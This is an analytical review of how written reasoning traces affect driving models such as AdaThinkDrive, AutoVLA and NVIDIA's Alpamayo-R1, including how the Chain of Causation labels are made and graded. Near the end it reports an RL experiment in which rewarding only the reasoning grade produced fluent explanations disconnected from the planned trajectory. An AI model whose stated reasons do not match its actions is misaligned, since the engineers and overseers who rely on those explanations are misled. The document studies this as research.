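Luo and colleagues sorted scenes by whether the car was near the edge of the road and whether an important object was present. Easy scenes had neither, and hard scenes had both. The table gives PDMS, with dashes where their comparison has no score.

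| Model | All scenes, before RL | All scenes, after RL | Easy scenes, after RL | Hard scenes, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 83.3 | 88.3 | 88.5 | – |
| Always reasons | 86.2 | 88.9 | – | 87.8 |
| AdaThinkDrive | – | 90.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 |

Reasoning added 2.9 points before RL but only 0.6 after it, because the model that never reasoned improved more during RL. RL may have taught that model directly some of what the other model had learned from the traces.

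The models before RL give the clearest evidence that difficulty matters. Luo and colleagues tested models of two sizes, and at both sizes the model with reasoning did worse than the one without it in easy scenes and better in the rest. This is plausible given their definition of difficulty, because the traces mainly discuss road edges and important objects, and an easy scene has little of either to describe. In one easy scene, the always-reasoning model identified an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away as important, called for a lane change, and planned a path that left the drivable area.

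Luo and colleagues taught AdaThinkDrive when to reason by adding a reward to its RL training. For each training scene, the model generated 12 answers, some with reasoning traces and some without. The reward normally went to answers without a trace in easy scenes and to answers with one in hard scenes. It switched to the other type of answer if that type was more common and had a higher average PDMS, above 0.9. The final model reasoned in 96% of hard scenes and skipped the trace in 84% of easy ones.

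The scores by difficulty suggest that little of AdaThinkDrive's overall lead of 1.4 points over the always-reasoning model came from choosing when to reason. AdaThinkDrive beat the never-reasoning model by 2.2 points in easy scenes, where it usually didn't reason either, and beat the always-reasoning model by 2.0 points in hard scenes, where it nearly always reasoned too.

A difference in training may explain more. AdaThinkDrive first learned to answer questions about driving scenes, which raised its score before RL from 86.2 to 87.5. The always-reasoning model's results before RL match the version without this stage on every measure, so that model appears to have skipped the stage. In a separate comparison, the additional reward raised the final score from 89.1 to 90.3, which is better evidence that learning to choose helps.

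*STEER* (2026) extends this approach by removing the need to label scenes as easy or hard beforehand. Its model compares the results of answers with and without reasoning to learn when to reason.

### The time that reasoning takes

AutoVLA takes 10.5 seconds on average to reason and plan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 146 metres. Even in the fast mode, the car travels 15 metres before the plan is ready. Zhou and colleagues had AutoVLA make a new plan every half second of simulated driving in CARLA, which presumably worked because the simulator paused until each plan was ready. A driving score from such a test does not account for the effect of the delay.

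Shorter traces reduce this delay considerably. AdaThinkDrive took 0.74 seconds on average, compared with 0.86 for the version that always reasoned and 0.68 for the version that never did. Choosing when to reason saved 0.12 seconds, or less than two metres of travel at the same speed. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* writes an explanation of about 100 words every time and takes 1.57 seconds, not much longer than AutoVLA after RL.

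Engineers have also tried to keep the reasoning while speeding up or removing the text. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates parts of the trace in parallel. Other models replace the words with latent tokens, which are numerical states that people cannot read. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, reports that such methods typically run five to ten times as fast as textual reasoning. The speedup can be smaller, as with OneVL, a model cited by Tang and colleagues. It scored 88.84 on NAVSIM in 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 in 6.58 seconds.

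### Comparisons from 2026

The earlier studies suggest that traces help most when they identify relevant objects and a driving decision, when the scene is difficult, and when the model has enough examples to learn from. Later work suggests that the quality of the traces also matters. *MindDriver* (2026) found that training on unfiltered traces from Qwen2.5-VL-72B made driving significantly worse than training without reasoning. Filtering the traces and asking Qwen to correct its errors gave the best results. AutoVLA's traces also came from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but Zhou and colleagues gave it the driver's action as a hint and corrected or discarded the errors their checkers found.

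*AutoVLA-D* (2026) tested whether the content of the reasoning text matters by replacing it with pause tokens, which carry no meaning. The model drafts a coarse trajectory, writes its reasoning, and then produces the final trajectory. After supervised training, the version with text scored 90.6 on NAVSIM and the one with pauses scored 90.5. On a stricter form of the score, the pauses did slightly better, with 85.3 against 84.9. Both versions had practised writing explanations in an earlier stage of training, so the explanations may already have helped as training labels.

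After RL, the version with text scored 92.0 and the version with pauses scored 89.1. This conflicts with AdaThinkDrive, where RL nearly eliminated the advantage of reasoning. *AutoVLA-D* attributes the gap to RL having difficulty improving a model without reliable reasoning to build on. That may be true of this model, but AdaThinkDrive's never-reasoning baseline gained five points from RL. The pause version lost 1.4 points during RL, so part of the gap may reflect a training run that went badly. Both studies give one score per version, and repeated runs would show how much of the difference is chance.

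In *LaST-VLA* (2026), a model that reasons in latent tokens scored 89.8 on NAVSIM without guidance on what the tokens should represent. Training them to represent the scene's physical layout and movement added 1.5 points. As with EMMA's object coordinates, information about where things are improved the plan, but here the model did not have to put it into words.

### What these tests can and cannot detect

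Small gains are hard to interpret on benchmarks where most models already do well. *AutoVLA-D* describes the error on nuScenes as nearly saturated at about 0.30 metres. On NAVSIM, AdaThinkDrive reached 90.3 in 2025 and AutoVLA-D 92.0 in November 2026. With scores this close, a gain of 0.6 points could come from a modest change in training or from chance. Average scores also make it hard to see rare failures, where an explanation of the scene might matter most.

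Of the four models, only SimLingo has a closed-loop comparison with and without text, which showed no clear benefit from the text. Zhou and colleagues also tested AutoVLA in closed loop, where it scored 78.84 on Bench2Drive, but they did not report results for an action-only version. NAVSIM falls between open-loop and closed-loop testing because it simulates the car following its plan, but the model plans only once and cannot react to the results of its own driving. Renz and colleagues argue that there is no evidence that open-loop results carry over to closed-loop driving.

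Even if reasoning reliably improved driving, that would not show that the trajectory follows the text. Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing models trained with and without reasoning cannot replace intervening on the text itself. Researchers have since done such an intervention on AutoVLA.

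## How NVIDIA's Chain of Causation labels are made

A driving model's explanations depend on the example explanations it learned from, and *MindDriver* found that training on unfiltered ones made driving worse than training on none. To control the quality of these examples, NVIDIA uses the Chain of Causation (CoC) format, which limits what an explanation may contain and which events it may cite. People produce some CoC labels, but a language model generates most of them.

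### Three faults in earlier explanations

*Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier collections of driving explanations on three grounds, with examples from the datasets DRAMA, CoVLA and Impromptu VLA. One is that some explanations are too vague about what the car should do. For example, one describes a person pushing a trolley along the road towards the car and ends "Please be cautious", which could mean braking, steering away or doing nothing yet. Another is that some explanations list facts that have no bearing on the decision, such as a caption for a car on a highway that mentions the sunny weather and the absence of a traffic light.

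The remaining fault is causal confusion, which NVIDIA uses to mean explaining a decision by events that happened after it. This can occur when the labeller watches the whole video, as the BDD-X workers could. If a car brakes and a cyclist rides out from behind a lorry two seconds later, a labeller who has seen both events may write that the car braked for the cyclist. A model trained on that label has to name a cyclist who isn't in its camera images, so it learns to make up causes.

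CoC has a rule to prevent each of these faults. Every label must state a definite driving decision, include only the factors that influenced it, and cite only what the cameras had recorded by the time of the decision.

### Choosing the moment to explain

NVIDIA first uses simple rules to find 20-second clips in which the driver makes a clear decision. The rules cover 16 kinds of scenario. In 11, the driver reacts to something immediate, such as a speed bump or a vehicle cutting in. In the other five, the driver prepares for a manoeuvre or considers whether one is needed, for example while waiting for a gap to change lanes.

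Suppose a clip shows a car following a white van towards a junction. The light is red, the van brakes, and nine seconds into the clip the car starts to slow. The label explains a single moment, the keyframe, which usually falls about half a second before the car's movement changes and is at 8.5 seconds in this clip. By then the driver has probably seen the reason to brake, but the car has not yet slowed, so its speed does not reveal the decision.

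Some scenarios need a different rule. When a driver stops for a traffic light, the keyframe is half a second before braking or when the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later. Otherwise, if the driver slowed while the light was still green, the label could cite a red light that had not yet appeared. When another vehicle cuts in, the keyframe is when that vehicle signals or starts to leave its lane, whichever is earlier. A driver preparing for a manoeuvre may wait several seconds, so those scenarios have a range of keyframes.

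### Finding the causes and the decision

The labeller first uses only the two seconds before the keyframe to list the critical components, the things that may have influenced the driver. These can include other road users, traffic lights, signs, lane markings, the shape of the road, the planned route and the weather. In the example, the list contains the van slowing ahead and the red light.

Alpamayo-R1 also receives two seconds of history, so the model has access to the same evidence. But the limit excludes older causes. If the driver slowed for a school sign that the car passed five seconds earlier, the labeller cannot list the sign. When nothing in the two-second history supports the decision, the labeller marks the cause as unobserved and gives a brief justification.

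The labeller then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about lateral movement from a fixed list.

| Type | Decision | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Set speed tracking | Holds or reaches a target speed with nothing in the way |
| Speed | Lead obstacle following | Keeps a safe time gap behind the vehicle ahead |
| Speed | Speed adaptation | Adjusts its speed for a curve, slope, bump or similar feature |
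| Speed | Gap-searching | Adjusts its speed to find or create a gap for a merge or lane change |
| Speed | Acceleration for passing | Speeds up to overtake a slower vehicle |
| Speed | Yield | Slows or stops to let a particular road user go first |
| Speed | Stop for static constraints | Stops at a red light, stop line or similar control point |
| Lateral | Lane keeping and centring | Stays between the lane lines |
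| Lateral | Merge or split | Joins or leaves a road, for example by a slip road |
| Lateral | Out-of-lane nudge | Briefly crosses a lane line to get round an obstacle |
| Lateral | In-lane nudge | Shifts within its lane to leave more room |
| Lateral | Lane change | Moves fully into the next lane |
| Lateral | Pull-over | Moves to the kerb, the shoulder or a stopping area |
| Lateral | Turn | Takes a different road at a junction or roundabout |
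| Lateral | Manoeuvre abort | Cancels a lateral movement and returns to the centre of the lane |

The car in the example slows to keep its distance from the van, so its speed decision is "lead obstacle following". Its lateral decision is "None" because it stays on course. The labeller writes the decision and its cause as a sentence, such as "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the van braking ahead."

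CoC decisions contain more information than meta-actions because they include part of the reason for the car's action. The meta-action "gentle decelerate" fits a car that is following a van, yielding to a pedestrian or stopping at a red light, whereas CoC has a separate decision for each.

### How people write and check the labels

Human labellers list the critical components in the first stage, then choose the decision and write the explanation in the second. NVIDIA's labelling tool separates the two seconds of history from the six seconds that follow. It displays the car's speed, acceleration and steering, and a map-like view with boxes around nearby objects. At the start of the second stage, labellers discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, so that the model does not learn to justify it.

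Another labeller checks every label, and experienced auditors check a further 10% to 20%, chosen according to how well each labeller has performed. All of them apply the same four rules:

- Each decision must have at least one cause from the first stage, unless the labeller marks the cause as unobserved.
- The cause must logically explain the decision. Circular explanations, wrong causes and missing conditions go back for correction.
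- The labeller should prefer the immediate cause to background conditions.
- If the driver's decision does not change, the label is "None".

The red light is missing from the example because immediate causes are preferred. NVIDIA gives a nearly identical illustration, in which the stopped vehicle in front is a better cause than the red light for a car that isn't first in the queue.

Labels can be looser than the format suggests. A reference label for an all-way stop mentions the stop sign and two other vehicles, then adds that "Ego will likely proceed after yielding to these vehicles" (ego is the car itself). That addition predicts the car's next action, and the labeller had already seen the six seconds in which it might happen.

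### How GPT-5 writes the labels

People cannot label hundreds of thousands of clips quickly, so NVIDIA automated the procedure. Software first applies fixed rules to the car's motion to assign one meta-action for speed and one for steering to every tenth of a second. There are seven speed meta-actions, such as "strong accelerate", and seven steering meta-actions, such as "sharp steer left". When a meta-action changes, the software treats that frame as a moment of decision and uses it to set the keyframe.

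This method takes little effort, but a change in movement is not always a new decision. In a lane change to the left, the driver typically steers left, steers briefly right to straighten the car, and then goes straight. The driver decides once, before the first movement, but the software could also pick the moment when the driver steers right.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then writes the label. It receives two video frames per second along with the car's trajectory, speed data and meta-actions. NVIDIA prompts it to take the critical components from the two seconds of history, which is only four or five frames, and to determine the decision from the following six seconds. GPT-5 ranks the components by importance and keeps only those it classifies as direct influences on the driver.

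In 2025, the CoC dataset contained 700,000 video segments, and humans had verified the labels for roughly 10% of them. It has since grown, and NVIDIA's fact page *LLM Info* (2026) lists about 3.7 million CoC traces for training Alpamayo 2 Super, the company's latest driving model. NVIDIA keeps that collection private, but outsiders can inspect 2,077 human-verified labels, which the company announced in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) and later began releasing. They can also run an open version of the labelling software, which needs no human annotation and lets users replace GPT-5 with another model.

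### How NVIDIA grades the labels

To measure the labels' quality, NVIDIA's researchers had GPT-5 grade 2,000 examples. They were concerned that a language model might hallucinate if it graded free text directly, so they broke the task into true-or-false questions about whether the decision is right, whether the causes are present, and whether the causes validly explain the decision. When people graded the same automatic labels, GPT-5 agreed with them 92% of the time.

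That figure is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how often people answered "true". If they did so 90% of the time, a grader that always answered "true" would agree with them 90% of the time without looking at the video.

By this measure, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form explanations, or about 2.3 times as high. *Alpamayo-R1* gives only the relative gain, so the two scores could be 23% and 10%, or 93% and 40%. If the maximum is 100%, the free-form explanations scored at most 43%.

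Part of the gain probably comes from the format. The questions are about a decision and its causes, and a CoC label must contain both. "Please be cautious" would do badly on such questions even if the person with the trolley was the reason the driver slowed down. The comparison is good evidence that CoC labels are more specific, but weaker evidence that they identify the right cause more often.

### Whether the labels are causal

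The rule against citing future events is an improvement, because nobody brakes for something that has not yet shown any sign of happening. But many things in the two seconds before braking did not cause it. In the example, the video is consistent with the driver slowing for the van, for the red light, or to look for a parking space.

If the driver would still have braked without the van, the van was not necessary for the decision. NVIDIA's labelling procedure doesn't test this. No one changes the scene, for example by removing the van or turning the light green, and no one asks the driver. Like the BDD-X workers, the labeller guesses the driver's reasons, whereas SimLingo's labels came from the driving program itself.

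The labeller also knows what the driver did. This knowledge is needed to choose a decision that matches the recorded trajectory, but it also affects the choice of causes. GPT-5 decides which components to keep after seeing that the car braked, so it can look for something that would justify braking. Choosing between "lead obstacle following" and "stop for static constraints" is a judgement about the cause, and the labeller makes it knowing what happened next. The tool for human labellers at least separates history from future, while GPT-5 has to keep them separate by following an instruction in its prompt.

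GPT-5 both writes and grades the labels, so it may repeat its own mistakes when grading. For example, if it tends to overlook speed bumps and wrongly identify pedestrians on the pavement as the cause, it may accept labels with the same error. Its 92% agreement with human graders partly guards against this. But those graders also had to infer the driver's reasons, so their agreement shows only that the labels are plausible.

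Some NVIDIA researchers have since raised related objections. In *CASCADE*, Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues (2026) argue that model-generated reasoning labels are hard to verify and that language-model judges are biased and inconsistent. They also object that earlier datasets, including the one for Alpamayo-R1, record only the action or object that triggered the driver's response.

Their dataset records longer chains, such as a car that stops because a van stops because of a stop sign. In the example above, such a chain would include the red light. CoC can teach a model about red lights through other clips, in which the car is first in the queue, but no single label connects the light, the van and the car. If the van runs the light, a model that has learned only to follow the van might not stop.

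Schmalfuss and colleagues had human experts label all 2,066 of their clips, which took half an hour to two hours per 20-second clip. At that rate, labelling 700,000 clips would take between 350,000 and 1.4 million hours, which explains the appeal of automatic labels. The experts' labels are more complete and easier to check, but like the automatic ones, they are judgements made from video.

NVIDIA has moved towards having its driving models write the labels. In August 2026, it described how Alpamayo 2 Super can label new clips, normally using the path the car went on to take. If that path is unavailable, the model can predict one and label the clip as if the car had followed it. The label then explains a manoeuvre that no driver made, and another model may learn from it as though it described real driving.

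NVIDIA's internal judge model scored these labels 0.652 for similarity to expert annotations on 8,000 clips, compared with 0.450 for labels from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. NVIDIA reports the same two numbers for a separate question-answering test, so one pair may be a mistake.

NVIDIA's public competition, the *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), scores explanations in a similar way. A judge model estimates how well each explanation agrees with a reference, and nobody changes the scene to check the stated cause. In NVIDIA's published results on its reasoning benchmark, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433. A model evidently doesn't have to be built for driving to write explanations that match the references.

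### NVIDIA's defence of imperfect labels

*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that automatic labels may contain wrong causal relationships but argues that they can still be useful. Causes in complicated traffic are often ambiguous, and both the human labels and the grading contain errors, so even a perfect labeller might not score 100%. NVIDIA values the automatic labels mainly because there are enough of them for large-scale training. Models trained on them planned more accurately than models trained without explanations, and NVIDIA expected RL and further training on human labels to correct some of the remaining errors.

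This is a reasonable defence of using the labels to improve driving. If a label gives the red light as the cause when the driver was watching the van, it still directs the model towards something relevant, and both are reasons to brake.

The defence is much weaker if people rely on the explanations. An engineer who reads "slowing for the red light" after a crash wants to know what the car responded to, and a model trained on wrong causes may repeat them fluently. Adding more labels helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out, but if GPT-5 makes the same mistake throughout the dataset, more of its labels will reinforce it.

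### Adding detected objects in WorkDrive

These errors are especially likely in unfamiliar scenes. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted the CoC procedure to roadworks, where cones and barriers may matter more than lane markings. They found that language models labelling these scenes tended to mention traffic lights and pedestrians, which are common in their training data, and to overlook the cones that determined where the car could go.

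The labelling model receives a list of what is in the scene. Separate vision programs detect objects, estimate their relative depth and track them from frame to frame. The detector looks for 45 kinds of roadwork object and 11 kinds of ordinary traffic object. Each entry on the list gives the object's type, its horizontal position and whether it is near, at a medium distance or far away. The list also separates objects in the car's driving corridor from those outside it.

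The labelling model then works in four steps:

1. It chooses the driving decisions from 28 categories, using frames from before and after the keyframe.
2. It identifies the causes without seeing the later frames.
3. It writes the explanation from the text of the previous steps, with no images, so that it can't introduce new visual evidence.
4. A judge model reviews the result against frames from the whole clip and scores it out of 10. Only labels that score at least 8 remain in the dataset.

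Withholding the later frames in the second step is stricter than NVIDIA's instruction to GPT-5, but some information about the future still gets through because the software draws the driving corridor around the path the car later took. Which objects are listed as inside the corridor therefore depends on what the driver did, and this could hide the real cause. If the driver swerved right to avoid a barrier, the barrier may lie outside the corridor and be listed as a background object.

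Jiang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-5.2 and tested it on ROADWork, a public dataset of drives through roadworks. They measured average displacement error (ADE) in pixels on the camera image because ROADWork does not give trajectories in metres. The same error in pixels corresponds to a larger distance on the road when it is further from the car.

| Training | ADE (pixels) | Collision rate |
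|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 12.10 | 14.66% |
| Adding the explanation | 11.87 | 12.34% |
| Adding the explanation and a meta-action | 11.01 | 11.49% |
| The same, followed by RL | 10.68 | 7.03% |

Jiang and colleagues report that roadwork CoC reduced average displacement error (ADE) by 9.0%, from 12.10 to 11.01 pixels. The explanation alone reduced ADE by only 1.9%, and the rest of the gain came when they also trained the model to output a steering meta-action, such as "steer left". They did not test the meta-action without the explanation, so the meta-action alone might have produced most of the gain. EMMA's driving decisions had a similar effect.

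The RL stage reduced ADE by a further 3.0%. It rewarded the model for a trajectory whose direction matched its meta-action, if the output was in the right format. The reward did not depend on whether the stated cause was right.

The list of detected objects helped mainly when the model also output a meta-action. When the labels were written without the list, the model that output both an explanation and a meta-action had an ADE of 11.37 pixels, so the list accounts for about a third of the 9.0% reduction. For the model that output only an explanation, the list reduced ADE by just 0.04 pixels. These are open-loop results from 110 validation clips, and Jiang and colleagues give a single figure for each version, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

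GPT-5.2 also judged the labels in the fourth step. On 100 labels, its pass-or-fail decisions matched one human annotator's 92% of the time. But when Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 plan a path through the roadworks without further training, its ADE was 16.09 pixels, worse than that of the small model trained on trajectories alone. They conclude that large models can identify cones and barriers but not how these should affect driving. When GPT-5.2 wrote the causal labels, it was given the object list and the driver's actual path.

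A list of detected objects makes it easier to check that a cone mentioned in an explanation exists, but not that the driver steered because of it. *DriveFoundry* (2026) extends this idea by giving each important object an identifier and linking it to a particular decision. Its pipeline, also based on NVIDIA's, combines fixed rules, a vision-language model and human correction. *DriveFoundry* trains the driving model directly on the links as well as the text.

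## What Chain of Causation training did for Alpamayo-R1's driving

NVIDIA tested whether CoC labels improve driving by training versions of its Alpamayo-R1 model on the same clips with and without them. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the version trained with CoC labels planned more accurately than the others, especially in hard scenes, and left the road less often in simulation. The paper also describes an RL experiment in which the model's explanations were graded much higher but its planned paths got slightly worse.

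### From camera images to a trajectory

Alpamayo-R1's backbone is a vision-language model that reads the scene and writes the reasoning trace. In the full-size model, the backbone is Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA trained to answer questions about the physical world. A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the trajectory.

A vision encoder first turns each camera image into tokens, 160 for an image of 448 by 280 pixels. The car's recent motion also becomes tokens, as does the planned route in versions that receive one. The backbone stores a set of numbers for every token it processes, which later steps can use. It then generates the reasoning trace one token at a time, using the numbers stored for all earlier tokens.

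The action expert produces the trajectory by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a plan over several small steps. The plan consists of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second. In training, the software mixes the driver's real values, a, with random noise, ε:

aₜ = t × a + (1 − t) × ε

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real plan), and the action expert learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the plan. If the driver braked at 2 m/s² (a = −2) and the noise ε is +1, the direction is −3. When the car drives, the expert starts from noise and normally takes ten steps, each a tenth of the direction it predicts. If it predicts −3 every time, the value falls from 1 to −2 in steps of 0.3. Equations of motion then convert the accelerations and curvatures into positions.

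At every step, the action expert reads the stored states of the images, the motion and the trace together. It combines them using attention, the same kind of weighted sum as in the BDD-X model. A single camera image supplies four times as many states as a 40-token trace. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that the decisions in a trace should directly condition or control the trajectory, but this design only makes the trace available to the action expert, which can learn to give it very little weight and plan from the images and motion instead.

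Even if an action expert relies on the trace, it may not rely on the words themselves. The backbone also uses the images when it computes the state for each word, so the state for "van" may include the van's distance, which the word doesn't convey.

### Three stages of training

The model first learns to drive from 80,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings made in 25 countries. At this stage, the backbone learns to output trajectories as 128 discrete tokens, two for each point. The action expert learns to produce the same trajectories by flow matching, but its training does not update the backbone.

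The next stage is SFT on the CoC dataset, and the last is RL with GRPO. RL on the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so NVIDIA focused on scenes where the model's probabilities conflicted with the rewards, such as those where it gave a high probability to an answer that scored badly, and added a similar number of random scenes to keep the training varied.

The RL stage has three rewards:

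- **Reasoning quality.** Another AI model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, compares the trace with the CoC label and grades it from 0 to 5. A trace earns 5 if its action and causes fully agree with the label and 1 if its action is wrong. An unrelated or opposite trace earns 0.
- **Consistency.** Software converts the trajectory into meta-actions and works out from the trace what the car was supposed to do. If the two match in both speed and steering, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0, including when the software cannot identify a driving decision in the trace.
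- **Trajectory quality.** This reward favours trajectories close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky movement.

The reasoning reward depends heavily on the labels, most of which GPT-5 wrote. Besides the two texts, the grading model receives only camera images from the last moment before the decision, so it can check that a pedestrian is present but can't easily tell whether the pedestrian is walking or standing still. NVIDIA expects the grades to be reliable anyway, because a model that is poor at writing driving explanations may still be good at judging them.

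The consistency reward depends on whether the car performs the manoeuvre described in the trace, not on whether the stated cause is the real one. In the earlier example of a car following a van towards a red light, a trace that reads "slow down for the red light" gets a 1 if the car slows, even if the model was responding only to the van. If the model plans to swerve but writes "keep lane", it can get the reward by changing either the trajectory to match the text or the text to match the trajectory.

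### Accuracy on recorded drives

For its main comparison, NVIDIA trained three versions of the model on the CoC clips. One produced only a trajectory, one wrote meta-actions first, and one wrote a CoC trace first. The table gives minADE6 over six seconds, in metres. The "ordinary" scenes are held-out CoC clips, so each contains a driving decision. The "hard" scenes come from a separate set of rare and difficult situations.

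| Scenes | Route given | Parameters | Trajectory only | Meta-actions | CoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Ordinary | No | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary | No | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |

CoC had the lowest error in all four tests. In hard scenes, it reduced the error by 0.126 metres, or nearly 13% (NVIDIA gives 12%). Meta-actions alone reduced it by 0.066 metres, about half as much. Simple rules derive the meta-action labels from the recorded trajectory, so the labels add no information about the road beyond what the trajectory contains. They may help for the same reason as EMMA's driving decisions, by giving the model a rough plan to refine.

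The other half of the gain came from something in the CoC traces that meta-actions lack, which may or may not be the causal explanation. The traces name objects that GPT-5 or a human labeller marked as important, so training on them gives the model another observer's knowledge of the scene. They also describe more specific decisions, such as yielding instead of just decelerating. NVIDIA could have tested whether the stated causes matter by training another version on the decisions alone, or on traces with causes taken from other clips.

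In ordinary scenes, the gain was smaller and the contribution of meta-actions varied. When the model was given the route, CoC reduced the error by 4.8%, and meta-actions achieved about a third of that reduction. In the three-billion-parameter model, CoC reduced the error by 7.0%, and meta-actions achieved nearly three quarters of that.

In the half-billion-parameter model without a route, meta-actions made planning slightly worse, and CoC improved it by only 1.6%. NVIDIA reports a 4.1% improvement, but that compares the CoC version with a base model that had no additional training on the CoC clips. Perhaps the small model often chose the wrong meta-action because it didn't know where the car was going, and then planned a trajectory to match. But the difference is less than two centimetres and NVIDIA gives no margins of error for these tests, so it may be due to chance.

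Using a larger model or more training data had effects of a similar size. In separate tests on NVIDIA's general driving data, a seven-billion-parameter model had 11% less error than a half-billion-parameter one. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to two million clips reduced error by 14%.

### Results in simulation

NVIDIA also had the trajectory-only and CoC versions drive through 75 difficult 20-second scenarios in its AlpaSim simulator. A run ended when the car left the road or had a close encounter with another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between these events. A second version of the score is meant to count only the close encounters for which the car was responsible.

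| Measure | Trajectory only | CoC |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| AlpaSim score | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.08 |
| AlpaSim score, at fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The clearest result is that the number of scenarios in which the car drove off the road fell from about 13 to about 8. If the ± figures are standard errors, this six-point difference has an uncertainty of about 3.6 points, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The AlpaSim score probably improved because of this reduction, since the car left the road far more often than it had close encounters. The close-encounter rates differ by about one scenario, and the at-fault scores are practically equal, so neither is evidence that CoC made the car safer around other road users.

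The at-fault score is hard to interpret. Excluding every close encounter but keeping all the off-road events would raise the trajectory-only model's score from 0.38 to only about 0.47. Its at-fault score is 0.86, so the metric must also exclude many off-road events or average the distances differently. If it excludes off-road events, it cannot reflect the one improvement that CoC appears to have made.

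NVIDIA also excluded events that happened when the car was more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images may be unreliable there. This could leave out some of the worst failures of both models.

These results come from the first version of *Alpamayo-R1*, from October 2025, which summarises them as a 35% reduction in off-road driving and a 25% reduction in close encounters. The abstract of the January 2026 revision gives a 35% reduction in close encounters and does not mention off-road driving. NVIDIA repeats the newer claim on its fact page. The close encounter rate in the first version fell from 4% to 3%, which is a 25% reduction, so the newer figure must come from different results or from confusing the two measures.

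NVIDIA's published simulator results don't include a version of the model that states only meta-actions, so the reduction in off-road driving could come from stating the manoeuvre without its cause. Changing the decoder had a much larger effect on the at-fault score. *Alpamayo-R1* tested this separately with two models of the same size, one with a decoder that writes the trajectory as discrete tokens and the other with a decoder that uses flow matching. Switching to flow matching raised the at-fault score from 0.59 ± 0.17 to 1.27 ± 0.34 and the share of trajectories with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%.

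### Learning from the text or writing it

The CoC version was trained on explanations and also wrote them in every test. Renz and colleagues tested SimLingo with and without written explanations, but NVIDIA did not test the CoC version without them, so its results cannot separate the effect of training on the text from the effect of writing it while driving. NVIDIA also did not control for the extra computation, whereas *AutoVLA-D* used pause tokens to do so.

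If the benefit came mainly from training on the text, the car could leave out the reasoning trace and react sooner, because writing the trace takes most of the model's time. On one of NVIDIA's workstation graphics cards, the model takes 99 milliseconds to produce a plan: about 3 to encode the images, 17 to process the input, 70 to write a 40-token trace and 9 to compute the trajectory. Without the trace, the total is 29 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds and 0.4 metres in 29.

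The flow-matching decoder also produces a trajectory in 9 milliseconds, while generating it as discrete tokens would take 222, so Alpamayo-R1 uses those tokens only in training.

The 99-millisecond figure probably does not describe the 10-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA later released. z-lab's *Alpamayo R1 10B* reports an average of 704 milliseconds on a single RTX PRO 6000, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 metres. z-lab's acceleration software reduces this to 155 milliseconds.

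NVIDIA also tested Alpamayo-R1 in a real car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. The company reports no comparable drives without the reasoning trace, so the tests show that the system can work on a real road but not that the explanations helped.

### Better explanations with less accurate plans

NVIDIA tested the reinforcement learning rewards on a half-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the Chain-of-Causation labels. In the table, "safety" is the trajectory-quality reward. All figures are for the most likely of six answers.

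| Training | ADE (metres) | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Training with the reasoning reward alone raised the grade for explanations from 3.1 to 4.5 and made close encounters less common, but the trajectory matched the text less often and ADE rose by seven centimetres. The experiment shows that an explanation's grade does not reliably indicate how accurate the accompanying plan is.

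*Alpamayo-R1* concludes that rewarding only the reasoning can produce fluent explanations that are disconnected from the action. For example, suppose the human driver yielded to a pedestrian, but the model wrote "keep speed" and planned to keep its speed. Its text and trajectory were consistent but both wrong. RL then teaches the model to write "yield to the pedestrian", which earns a better grade. If the trajectory does not change, the text is now right but no longer matches what the model plans to do.

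If the text determined the trajectory, better text should have led to better plans. The result therefore suggests that the trajectory depended only weakly on the text. This evidence is less direct than an experiment that changes only the text, because RL changed the network as well as the traces it wrote.

Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and reduced ADE to 1.92 metres, 9.4% below the SFT model's. In one example, the SFT model's explanation was that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped partway and never moved off. After RL with the consistency reward, the model's trajectory included both the stop and the acceleration.

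Together, these two rewards can indirectly move the model's trajectory closer to the human driver's. The reasoning reward trains the model to write text that matches the manoeuvre in the label, which is what the driver did, and the consistency reward trains it to produce a trajectory that matches the text. This would work even if the model gave the wrong causes, as long as it named the right manoeuvre.

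The rate of close encounters was lowest when NVIDIA added a safety reward for the driving itself, which cut the rate from 6.2% to 3.7% and barely changed the other measures. The experiment didn't include a model trained with the safety reward alone, so we can't tell whether a model would have become just as safe without any reward for its explanations.

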